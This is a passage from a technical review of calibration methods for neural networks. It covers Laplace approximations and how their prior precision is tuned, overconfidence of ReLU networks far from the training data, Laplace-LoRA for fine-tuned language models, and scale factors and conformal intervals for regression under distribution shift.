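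The effect on predictions can be much larger in real networks, where the data leave many directions undetermined. Pal and Rai trained a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and made 20 copies with randomly rescaled units. The copies had the same logits to within rounding error. The selected $\lambda$ varied by a factor of 4.14, and the probability of a class for the same image differed by up to 0.26 between copies. The spread in $\log\lambda$ across the copies was 22 times the spread across 20 networks trained from scratch. But the average NLL varied less across the copies than across the networks trained from scratch.

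For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a last-layer approximation tuned by marginal likelihood lowered the NLL from 0.88 to 0.76. After the channels were randomly rescaled, the same method gave an NLL of 1.04, which was worse than no correction. Average confidence fell to 56%, although the network is right about 79% of the time.

Networks are not normally rescaled at random, but training with weak weight decay may still leave each unit's incoming and outgoing weights far from balance. They are balanced at a true minimum of the loss with weight decay, because that makes the penalty as small as possible without changing the function. The rescaled copies are therefore not at the peak of any posterior. Pal and Rai trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.00001 and no normalisation layers, and did not rescale it. Tuning by marginal likelihood over all layers gave an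 average confidence of 53% at an accuracy of 77%.

The proposed remedy is to bring the network to a standard scale before fitting $\lambda$, for example by making each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal in size. Every rescaled copy of the network then gives the same answer. This lowered the convolutional network's NLL from 0.877 to 0.734 and its ECE from 24.8% to 13.0%, but the network remained clearly underconfident. It changed little on the ResNets, which were already close to balance. Normalisation layers break the rescaling symmetry, so the remedy applies only to the last layer of networks that have them.

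### Does validation tuning escape the problem?

Pal and Rai tested only the marginal likelihood, but their one-unit example also shows what validation tuning would do. The output variance depends on $\lambda$ only through $\lambda/q$. If the validation NLL is lowest at a ratio of 0.2, validation tuning selects $\lambda = 0.4$, 1.8 and 20 for the three rows of the table, and the variance is 0.83 in each. With one unit, validation tuning therefore completely removes the effect of $q$ on the variance. The selected $\lambda$ rises with $q$, whereas under the marginal likelihood it falls.

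With several units, retuning $\lambda$ may not undo a rescaling. If a second unit of the same kind responds only to negative inputs, and both units start with $q = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the output variance at $\lambda = 0.4$ is 0.83 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Rescaling only the first unit by $\alpha = 10$, with $\lambda$ still at 0.4, raises the variance at $x = 1$ to 1.00 and leaves it at 0.83 at $x = -1$. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 restores 0.83 at $x = 1$ but reduces the variance at $x = -1$ to 0.09. No single $\lambda$ restores both variances, so the best compromise depends on how many validation inputs fall on each side of zero.

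Validation tuning still has a safeguard that the marginal likelihood lacks. As $\lambda$ grows, the variance goes to zero and the predictions return to those of the original network. If the grid extends far enough, the selected $\lambda$ can't give a noticeably worse validation NLL than the original network. A practitioner who prefers the marginal likelihood can get much of the same protection by checking that the approximation lowers the NLL on a small labelled set. Those who tune on validation data can also balance the weights first, which makes the result independent of how training scaled the units.

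## What a tuned prior precision does far from the training data

Most inputs in a validation set resemble the training data. The prior precision $\lambda$ that suits those inputs may be a poor choice for inputs far from the training data, where many networks become most confident.

### Why a fixed temperature does not help

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network built from linear layers and the ReLU activation function is almost always overconfident far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and scale it up to $2x$, $3x$ and so on. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the logit of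 class $k$ at $\delta x$ is

$$z_k(\delta x) = \delta\,u_k^\top x + c_k$$

for some fixed $u_k$ and $c_k$. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\delta$, so the confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes have the same $u_k$ in any region. It covers convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones.

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ divides the gaps between them by $T$, but the gaps still grow without limit as the input is scaled up. Suppose a two-class network has log-odds of 2 at a familiar input and 20 at the same input scaled up tenfold. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at the familiar input from 88% to 73%, but the confidence at the scaled input is still 99.995%. Lowering the confidence at the scaled input to 60% takes a temperature of about 49, which leaves the familiar input at 51%.

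Pixel values have a fixed range, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on bounded inputs therefore can't come arbitrarily close to 1. It can still come very close, and for this case Hein and colleagues propose a training method that searches around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, then trains the network to be less confident there.

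### How weight uncertainty limits the confidence

A Laplace approximation can limit a network's confidence far from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved this in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* for two-class networks that use the probit approximation. This approximation divides the logit $z$ by $\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v}$, where $v$ is the logit's variance.

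In the last-layer version, $z = \hat{w}^\top\phi$ and $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features that enter the final layer, $\hat w$ the trained weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to $\delta$, in some direction $r$. The logit then grows like $\delta$ and its variance like $\delta^2$, so the corrected logit settles at

$$\frac{|\hat{w}^\top r|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,r^\top\Sigma\,r}} \;\le\; \frac{\|\hat w\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,s_{\min}}},$$

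where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The confidence therefore stays below a fixed value that is less than 1. A similar bound holds when all the layers have uncertain weights. Since the last layer alone is enough, the paper's title recommends being Bayesian "even just a bit".

The proof requires only that the distribution over the weights be Gaussian. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried a Gaussian whose variance was the same in every direction and did not depend on the training data. It also kept confidence below 1 far from the data, but confidence near the data no longer followed where the data lay.

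For a Laplace approximation, $\Sigma = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, so $s_{\min} = 1/(h_{\max} + \lambda)$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The upper limit on the confidence becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\|\hat w\|\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}(h_{\max} + \lambda)}\right)$$

The bound can be too weak to be useful. If the weights have length 5, $h_{\max} = 100$ and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is $\sigma(80)$, which rounds to 1 in double precision. The actual limit depends on the direction $r$ and can be much lower.

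### The effect of λ near the data and far away

Lowering $\lambda$ softens every prediction, but Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the effect has a limit. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the variance approaches a maximum set by the curvature, and the corrected logit is then at most

$$\frac{|z|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\|J\|^2/h_{\max}}},$$

where $J$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies by $h_{\max}$, but its proof requires dividing.)

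Suppose a model has a single last-layer weight, equal to 2, with a curvature of 0.5. The feature is 1 near the training data and 10 far away, so the logits are 2 and 20. Near the data, the model is right on 86% of inputs.

| $\lambda$ | Confidence near the data | Confidence far away | Validation NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | almost 1 | 0.407 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.405 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.409 |

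The validation data affect only the second and fourth columns. Validation tuning would choose a $\lambda$ near 1, but the margin is so small that it takes about 7,000 validation examples before the NLL at $\lambda = 1$ is lower than the NLL at $\lambda = 100$ by two standard errors. With 200 examples, the sample accuracy exceeds 88% nearly one time in five. In that case the original network is not overconfident on the validation set, so the best $\lambda$ is infinite and the limit on confidence far from the training data disappears.

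Kristiadi and colleagues consider the validation NLL inadequate for this purpose because it takes into account only points close to the training data. Daxberger and colleagues describe the result as a tendency towards overconfidence on outliers. Setting $\lambda$ as low as possible would make the model underconfident on familiar inputs, and would reduce the overconfidence on outliers without removing it. Even at $\lambda = 0$, the example's confidence is 82% near the data and 90% far away.

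The far input has the higher confidence in every row. For networks without constant terms in their layers, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that once a ray enters its final region, the confidence can only rise towards its limit. Distance alone therefore doesn't lower such a model's confidence. Far from the data, confidence is low only along directions in which the training data left the weights uncertain. In the previous section's two-feature example, the weights had curvatures of 100 and 0.1. If both weights are 2 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the far-away confidence tends to 81% along the rarely active feature but is practically 1 along the common one. Lowering $\lambda$ gives almost no protection against an extreme version of a familiar input.

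### Tuning λ with outliers

Kristiadi and colleagues add a second term to the objective, computed on a set of outliers $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_m$ that need no labels. With $m$ validation examples as well, the chosen $\lambda$ minimises

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \mathcal{D}, \lambda) \;-\; \frac{c}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{H}\bigl[p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}_i, \mathcal{D}, \lambda)\bigr]$$

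Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the prediction, and $c$ sets the weight given to uncertainty on outliers relative to the accuracy of the probabilities on familiar data. They used $c = 0.25$, with images of random noise as the outliers.

If we use the far input in the example as the outlier, its entropy is almost 0 at $\lambda = 100$, 0.10 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.28 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The objective is then 0.407, 0.379 and 0.340, respectively. The lowest of the three $\lambda$ values now gives the best objective, and the differences are large enough to detect with a small sample.

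The new objective is no longer a proper score. It rewards uncertainty on the outliers whether or not the model would have been right about them, which is reasonable for inputs that belong to none of the classes. For distorted pictures of familiar classes, on which the network may still be fairly accurate, the same term can cause underconfidence. The result also depends on $c$ and on the choice of outliers, neither of which the validation data can settle. (A temperature can be fitted to outliers too, but the growth of the logits defeats it in the same way.)

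### Tests on scaled noise and foreign images

To test the theory on two-class problems, Kristiadi and colleagues trained a separate network on the two most easily confused classes of each of four image datasets. They then tested each network on 2,000 noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100. With two classes, the lowest possible confidence is 50%. Average confidence on the noise was 96% to 100% with temperature scaling. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, it was 68% on MNIST and 51% to 54% on the other three datasets.

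On the MNIST pair, this lowered average confidence on ordinary test digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. The network had become clearly underconfident unless it got about a fifth of them wrong, which is unlikely for handwritten digits.

The theorems don't cover more than two classes, but the experiments do. These are average confidences for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Images | No correction | Temperature | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
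|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| House numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 74.5% | 66.9% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| Noise, scaled up 2,000 times | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| Noise within the pixel range, altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The Laplace approximation made the largest difference on scaled noise, the case that the theory describes. This was also a favourable test, because $\lambda$ had been tuned with unscaled noise as the outliers. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one, so 50% is no better than chance. Compared with no correction, the last-layer approximation raised it from 11% to 100% on scaled noise, but only from 95.8% to 96.4% on photographs of house numbers, which were a harder test.

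For the last row, Kristiadi and colleagues started from ordinary noise images and changed the pixels step by step to maximise the original network's confidence, while keeping them valid images. The Laplace approximations were nearly as confident on these images as the original network. Limiting confidence far from the training data therefore does not prevent overconfidence on unusual inputs closer to it.

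MNIST with all ten digits was an exception even on scaled noise, where the last-layer version had a confidence of 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the covariance of the weights was too small, which would put the theoretical limit close to 1. The all-layers version lowered the confidence to 55.6%.

They also report that the Laplace approximations were about as well calibrated on familiar data as temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version and temperature scaling both had an ECE of 3.6%. These ECEs probably don't follow the standard definition. On MNIST, the uncorrected network had an average confidence of 99.2% and an ECE of 6.7%. Under the usual weighting, that would require an error rate of at least 5.9%, several times the normal rate for such a network on digits.

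### More flexible ways to set the uncertainty

*Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* describes tuning a single $\lambda$ as a very limited form of calibration, and proposes adding hidden units to the trained network that affect only its uncertainty. The weights leading from these units to the original network are fixed at zero, so the logits don't change. But the gradient of the logit with respect to such a zero weight is the unit's activation $a(x)$, which need not be zero. If the weight has curvature $h$ and no correlation with the others, it adds

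$$\frac{a(x)^2}{h + \lambda}$$

to the variance. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights into the new units so that the predictions have low entropy on validation data and high entropy on outliers.

In the one-weight example with $\lambda = 1$, suppose we add a unit whose activation $h$ is 0 on all the familiar inputs and 50 on the far one. The variance at the far input rises from 67 to 2,567 and the confidence there falls from 98% to 65%, while the confidence near the data stays at 86%. Without the added unit, no value of $\lambda$ could produce both of these confidence levels.

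The paper tested the units on a CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, using downscaled ImageNet photographs as outliers for both the units and the outlier-based tuning of $\lambda$. The table shows average confidence over six out-of-distribution datasets. The last column gives the share of out-of-distribution images that meet a confidence threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images meet it.

| Method | Confidence on foreign images | Foreign images admitted |
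|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.2% | 53.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Laplace, $\lambda$ from weight decay | 70.7% | 48.5% |
| The same, with added units | 63.8% | 39.5% |
| Laplace, $\lambda$ tuned with outliers | 42.8% | 23.7% |
| The same, with added units | 35.1% | 22.9% |

The choice of $\lambda$ mattered more than the choice between a temperature and a Laplace approximation. With $\lambda$ taken from weight decay, the Laplace approximation was more confident on foreign images than temperature scaling. Tuning $\lambda$ with outliers lowered the confidence by a further 28 points and halved the share of foreign images admitted. The halved share is more valuable because it shows that the method separates foreign from familiar images better, and doesn't just lower confidence everywhere.

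The units took about 20 seconds to train. They helped less once $\lambda$ had been tuned with outliers. With $\lambda$ tuned this way, they raised the confidence of a network trained on house numbers from 47.3% to 52.1% on foreign images. ImageNet photographs probably resemble some of the foreign test images, so the gains might be smaller on less familiar kinds of outlier.

*Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) simplifies the approximation instead. The method computes the curvature, uses it to choose $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood, and then discards it. The covariance becomes $I/\lambda$, so the variance of a logit is $\|\phi\|^2/\lambda$ and depends only on the length of the feature vector. Without the curvature, the variance grows without limit as $\lambda$ falls. In the one-weight example, $\lambda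 = 0.1$ would give 73% confidence far from the data, but confidence near the data would fall to 71%.

On six tests with out-of-distribution images, their version beat the best standard last-layer approximation on AUROC in four, tied in one and lost in one, with differences of at most about 0.6 points. Its advantage shrank and then reversed as they replaced five dissimilar classes, one by one, with five kinds of tree. They conclude that the curvature is least informative when the classes are easy to separate.

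On the paper's four CIFAR tests, the standard Kronecker-factored version, also with $\lambda$ chosen by marginal likelihood, matched the AUROC of the plain network's confidence to within 0.03 points. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the plain network did better than every Laplace version. A Laplace approximation with a poorly chosen $\lambda$ may therefore add nothing to the detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

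### Laplace approximations under natural shift

Daxberger and colleagues compared two last-layer approximations with several other methods. One was the default in their software library, which chooses $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood. The other was the variant they had found most robust to shift, which uses a fuller estimate of the curvature. The foreign images for their CIFAR-10 network were house numbers, scenes and CIFAR-100 photographs:

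| Method | Confidence on foreign images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Laplace, robust variant | 55.7% | 92.4% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 65.4% | 94.0% |

The robust variant lowered confidence by 20 points but barely changed how well confidence separated the foreign images from the familiar ones. In that respect, it acted like a higher temperature. The ensemble remained more confident but separated the two groups better.

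The robust variant had the best calibration of all the methods on distorted CIFAR-10 images and rotated digits, but slightly worse calibration on undistorted images. The Gaussian process that Lehmann and colleagues tried on cloudy satellite images had a similar tradeoff, but it lost much more on unshifted images.

A cleaner test of validation tuning uses WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts. Daxberger and colleagues took existing trained networks for five of them. Two were Camelyon17 and FMoW, the tissue and satellite images from Zhang and colleagues' tests. The others were:

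- CivilComments, toxicity of online comments that mention different demographic groups.
- Amazon, sentiment of product reviews by different reviewers.
- PovertyMap, household wealth estimated from satellite images of different countries.

"Laplace Redux" tuned both the temperature and the prior precision $\lambda$ by minimising the NLL on validation data from before the shift, so temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation each had one number to tune, using the same data. For PovertyMap, a regression task, a noise scale was tuned instead of a temperature. On the shifted data, the last-layer Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the uncorrected networks, and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles.

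The last-layer Laplace approximation didn't clearly beat temperature scaling, even though it can adapt to each input. One likely reason is that it depends on an input only through its features. If an image from a new hospital produces features much like those of familiar images, the approximation gives it no higher variance and softens all their predictions by similar amounts. In theory, a Laplace approximation has an advantage on inputs with extreme or unusual features, but these may be rare under natural shifts.

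### Fine-tuned language models

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA, their method for fine-tuned language models, on questions unlike those used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and chose $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood on the same questions. They then tested the model on two other sets of science questions (the ARC tasks) and on four subject areas from MMLU. The Laplace columns refer to the version that covers all the LoRA weights:

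| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, no correction | ECE, Laplace | NLL, no correction | NLL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 79% | 16.1% | 6.4% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Easy | 78% | 15.8% | 6.2% | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 68% | 22.2% | 8.8% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Health | 48% | 34.2% | 17.9% | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Computer science | 42% | 34.2% | 15.8% | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41% | 38.4% | 25.5% | 2.19 | 1.58 |
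| Law | 37% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 2.12 | 1.74 |

On the two similar sets, the approximation removed about 60% of the ECE, as much as on OpenBookQA itself. On the MMLU subjects it removed 30% to 54%. The improvement carried over, but the model was still quite overconfident. MMLU questions have four options, and a model that gives each one a probability of 25% has an NLL of 1.39. Even after the correction, the model's NLL was higher than that on health, engineering and law, and only slightly lower on computer science.

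The last-layer version hardly helped. Its ECE was within 4 points of the uncorrected model's on every test, and slightly higher on engineering. Dropout and ensembles had higher ECE and NLL than the full version on all six shifted tests. The comparison didn't include temperature scaling, which might have given most of the same improvement here, as it did on familiar questions.

Yang and colleagues reran the shifted tests with $\lambda$ tuned on validation data, and report that both versions typically still had better ECE and NLL than the other methods. The theorems about confidence far from the training data don't explain these results, because a language model's attention layers aren't piecewise linear and a law question isn't a scaled-up science question. The approximation can help only to the extent that questions on a new subject depend on weights that the fine-tuning data left uncertain.

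## Fitting the noise scale in regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as a child's age from an image of the hand. Many such models also predict the likely size of their error, usually as a Gaussian with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Practitioners can correct $\sigma$ after training with a single factor $s$, much as they correct a classifier's logits with a temperature.

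### What calibration means for a number

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) defines calibration by coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. A 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time, and the same should hold at every other level. For a Gaussian prediction, the 95% interval runs from $\mu - 1.96\sigma$ to $\mu + 1.96\sigma$.

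Coverage is an average over all inputs, so intervals can have the right coverage even when their widths are unrelated to the errors. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. They simulated data whose noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, and gave each prediction a random $\sigma$ between 1 and 10. After Kuleshov and colleagues' recalibration, the intervals had almost exactly the right coverage at every level.

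Levi and colleagues propose a stricter definition, which requires the mean squared error among all inputs with the same predicted $\sigma$ to equal $\sigma^2$. To measure how far a model is from this, they sort the predictions into bins by $\sigma$, compare the actual and predicted error in each bin, and average the relative gaps to get the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). A model that predicts the same $\sigma$ for every input has an ENCE of zero if that $\sigma$ equals its overall root mean squared error, so they also report how much the predicted $\sigma$ varies.

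### The best factor

Let $r_i = (y_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ be the standardised residual of validation example $i$, its error in units of the predicted standard deviation. If every $\sigma_i$ is multiplied by $s$, the average NLL is

$$L(s) = \log s + \frac{1}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2 + \text{const}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2,$$

so the best $s^2$ is the mean squared standardised residual. If three errors are 2, −3 and 6 and their predicted standard deviations are 1, 2 and 3, the residuals are 2, −1.5 and 2, and $s = 1.85$. The fit needs no optimiser and leaves every $\mu$ unchanged. (The objective printed in Levi and colleagues' paper has a wrong sign, and minimising it as printed would send $s$ to zero.)

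If the residuals are Gaussian, the relative standard error of $s$ is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 7% with 100 examples. Outliers can change $s$ by more than this. If 99 residuals have a mean square of 1 and the hundredth residual is 10, $s$ rises from 1 to 1.41, and the 95% intervals then cover more than 99% of the ordinary errors.

Conformal prediction is less sensitive to this because it uses a quantile instead of a mean square. For 95% intervals, it finds the value $q$ that 95% of the $|r_i|$ fall below, with a small correction for sample size, and predicts $\mu \pm q\sigma$. This guarantees at least 95% coverage on average if the held-out and new examples are exchangeable (every ordering of them is equally likely), but distribution shift breaks that condition.

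### Recalibrating every quantile

Kuleshov and colleagues adjust the whole predicted distribution:

1. For each calibration example, compute the probability $F(y)$ that the model gave to outcomes no higher than the observed one.
2. For each level $p$, count the share of examples for which this probability is at most $p$.
3. Fit a function $R$ to these pairs with isotonic regression.
4. For a new input, replace every $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

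If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. It can correct for skewed or heavy-tailed errors, which a single scale factor can't. On eight small public datasets, it reduced the average calibration error of a Bayesian neural network from 0.12 to 0.03, where the error is a sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For Bayesian linear regression, it made calibration slightly worse on two of the eight. Kuleshov and colleagues warn that the correction can make quantiles worse if there are too few data or the distribution shifts.

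Levi and colleagues compared this method with a single factor on an object detector, which predicts the position and size of boxes around cars and people. They trained it on everyday photographs, calibrated it on about 6,000 road scenes and tested it on about 1,500 others. These are the ENCEs:

| Output | No correction | Single factor | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
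| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Factors of only 1.1 to 1.2 were enough. The calibration images came from the new dataset, so the experiment shows that a single factor can repair calibration after a shift, but not whether a factor fitted before the shift would still work.

Medical networks needed larger corrections. In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021), which extends their 2020 conference paper, Laves, Ihler and colleagues fitted $s$ for three networks on each of four tasks. All 12 were overconfident, with factors from 1.26 to 3.98. The reason is similar to the one for classifiers. Networks make smaller errors on the training data than on new data, and they learn $\sigma$ from the smaller errors. In one network that estimated age from hand images, the 90%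 intervals contained only about 50% of the true ages. Its factor was 2.54, which would imply 48% coverage if the errors were Gaussian, close to the observed value.

They also tried a small neural network as a more flexible correction. On the smallest dataset, which had 600 validation images, the network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36. The single factor raised it only to 0.15.

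### A shift that the scale can't correct

Suppose the validation errors have a standard deviation of 2 and no bias, and the practitioner sets $s$ so that the predicted standard deviation is also 2. The 95% interval is then $\mu \pm 3.92$. In use, the model begins to predict 3 units too low, perhaps because a sensor has drifted. The true value now falls inside the interval only if the noise is between −6.92 and 0.92, which happens about 68% of the time. The table compares this with a shift that doubles the noise instead:

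| Change | Coverage, old scale | Best new standard deviation | Coverage, new scale | NLL, old scale | NLL, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2 | 95% | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Bias of 3 | 68% | 3.61 | 98% | 3.24 | 2.70 |
| Noise doubles | 67% | 4 | 95% | 3.61 | 2.81 |

Coverage drops by almost the same amount whether the noise doubles or the predictions become biased. Refitting $s$ corrects exactly for the doubled noise. For the bias, the best $s$ gives an interval 14.1 units wide, whereas adding 3 to every prediction would restore the original NLL with an interval of 7.8 units. A practitioner with a few labelled examples from the new data should therefore check the average signed error before refitting $s$.

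### Noise and weight uncertainty

A Bayesian regression model has two sources of predicted error. With a Laplace approximation, the predictive variance at input $x$ is

$$v(x) + \sigma^2,$$

where $v(x)$ is the variance due to uncertain weights and $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the noise. More data would reduce $v(x)$, which is epistemic uncertainty, but not $\sigma^2$. The prior precision $\lambda$ controls $v(x)$, and Daxberger and colleagues point out that performance depends on the settings of both the prior and the likelihood, which includes $\sigma^2$.

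Validation NLL depends only on the sum. Suppose $v(x)$ is about the same for all validation inputs and the errors have a mean square of 4. A noise variance of 4 with no weight variance fits these data exactly as well as a noise variance of 3 with a weight variance of 1. Now take an input with features five times as large, which multiplies the weight variance by 25:

| Fit | Variance on validation inputs | Variance far away | 95% interval far away |
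|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 4, weights 0 | 4 | 4 | ±3.9 |
| Noise 3, weights 1 | 4 | 28 | ±10.4 |

The validation score gives no reason to prefer either fit. A scaling factor like the one Laves and colleagues use doesn't help choose between them, because it multiplies the noise variance and the weight variance by the same amount and leaves their ratio unchanged.

With a lot of training data, the problem is instead that validation NLL barely responds to $\lambda$, as in the earlier classification examples, because the weight variance is small compared with the noise variance. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the weight variance averaged over the training inputs is $\sigma^2\gamma/n$, where $\gamma$ is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the $n$ training examples determine. With 100 such directions, it is a third of the noise variance for 300 examples, as in the second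 fit, and a thousandth for 100,000 examples.

A network trained to predict its own $\sigma(x)$ can also fail to separate the two sources. According to *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021), a Gaussian fitted by NLL merges them into one $\sigma$ if the model underfits. Where data are missing, the network tends to interpolate between the regions on either side and underestimate the epistemic part.

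### What could separate them

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) notes that a single error can't be divided between noise and model uncertainty without assuming some smoothness and knowing something about one of the two. Extra information can come from three sources.

**Validation inputs with varied weight uncertainty.** Suppose squared errors average 4 on ordinary inputs and 28 on inputs whose weight variance is 25 times as large. If the noise variance is the same on both, it must be 3, and the weight variance on ordinary inputs must be 1. With Gaussian errors, the difference between the two averages reaches two standard errors with about a dozen examples of each kind. If the weight variance only ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, that takes about 1,600 of each. Even a clear difference could have another cause, since the noise may also be larger on unusual inputs.

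Repeated measurements $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the same input share the same prediction, so the model's error cancels in their difference. Half the mean of $(y_1 - y_2)^2$ therefore estimates the noise variance alone. If it comes to 3 while the mean squared error is 4, the model's error accounts for the remaining 1. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) builds a training method on such pairs, in which the model predicts $y_1$ from the input and then $y_2$ from the input and $y_1$. If the model already predicted the mean exactly, $y_1$ would not help it predict $y_2$. Few datasets contain repeats, though, and repeats on familiar inputs don't show how fast the model's error grows on unfamiliar ones.

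**The marginal likelihood.** Noise is independent from one training example to the next, whereas an error in the weights affects many examples at once. For a linear model, the marginal likelihood is highest when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{sum of squared training errors}}{n - \gamma}$$

With 300 examples, 100 directions and a mean squared training error of 2, this gives $600/200 = 3$. The weight variance is then 1, and the expected squared error on new inputs is 4. The calculation uses the gap between training and validation error, which you can't measure with the validation set alone. It is much less reliable for a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly, because both the numerator and $n - \gamma$ can be close to zero.

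### One scale for errors of different sizes

A single factor also works poorly when the size of the errors varies in ways that the model's $\sigma(x)$ doesn't capture. Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 1 for every input, but the true value is 1 for half of them and 3 for the rest. The best factor is $s = \sqrt{(1 + 9)/2} = 2.24$, and the 95% intervals extend 4.38 either side of the prediction. They cover almost all outcomes in the low-noise half and 86% in the high-noise half, or 93% overall. Conformal prediction would extend the intervals to 4.93 either side, which gives 95% coverage overall but only 90% in the high-noise half.

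Like a temperature, both corrections depend on the mix of inputs. If the model receives only hard inputs in use, coverage falls to 86% or 90%. Checking Levi and colleagues' stricter definition doesn't reveal the problem, because the scaled model predicts a variance of 5 everywhere and its mean squared error on the validation set is also 5. The remedy is a better $\sigma(x)$ or a factor that varies with the input. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), for example, adjusts an object detector's variances according to how unusual each input is.

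### Weather, medical images and engineering

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents a large test built from real weather records. The training data cover September 2018 to early April 2019 in tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted test data cover May to July 2019 in snowy and polar ones. Ten boosted-tree models, trained to minimize NLL, predict the mean and variance of the air temperature. The root mean squared error of their combined prediction rises from 1.52 °C on familiar data to 2.37 °C on shifted data. If the errors were Gaussian, nominal 95% intervals with the width that suited the familiar data would cover about 79% of the shifted data.

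Malinin and colleagues tested how well the predicted variance ranks the errors. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) used the same benchmark to test how well the variance matches the size of the errors. The ENCE was 1.08 for the ten models together and 3.55 for a single model. If errors exceeded the predicted standard deviation in every bin, they were on average about 2.1 and 4.6 times as large as predicted, respectively. The paper reports only one ENCE for each, so it isn't clear how much of the miscalibration the shift caused.

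Image regression has the same weakness. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten methods on eight shifted datasets, four of them medical. For one dataset, networks were trained to estimate the volume of a heart chamber from images taken at the end of a contraction, when it is small, and tested on images taken just before a contraction, when it is large. All ten methods, including conformal prediction, were well calibrated on data without a shift but highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

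The most detailed test is recent. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, tuning everything on data from before the shift. Under the mild shift, the new inputs still overlapped with the old ones. The severe shift meant extrapolation on five datasets, for example to concrete older than any in the training data. On the other two, it meant a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter. These are average coverages of nominal 95% intervals, with the width as a share of the target's full range:

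| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, one width for all inputs | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process with a conformal factor | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
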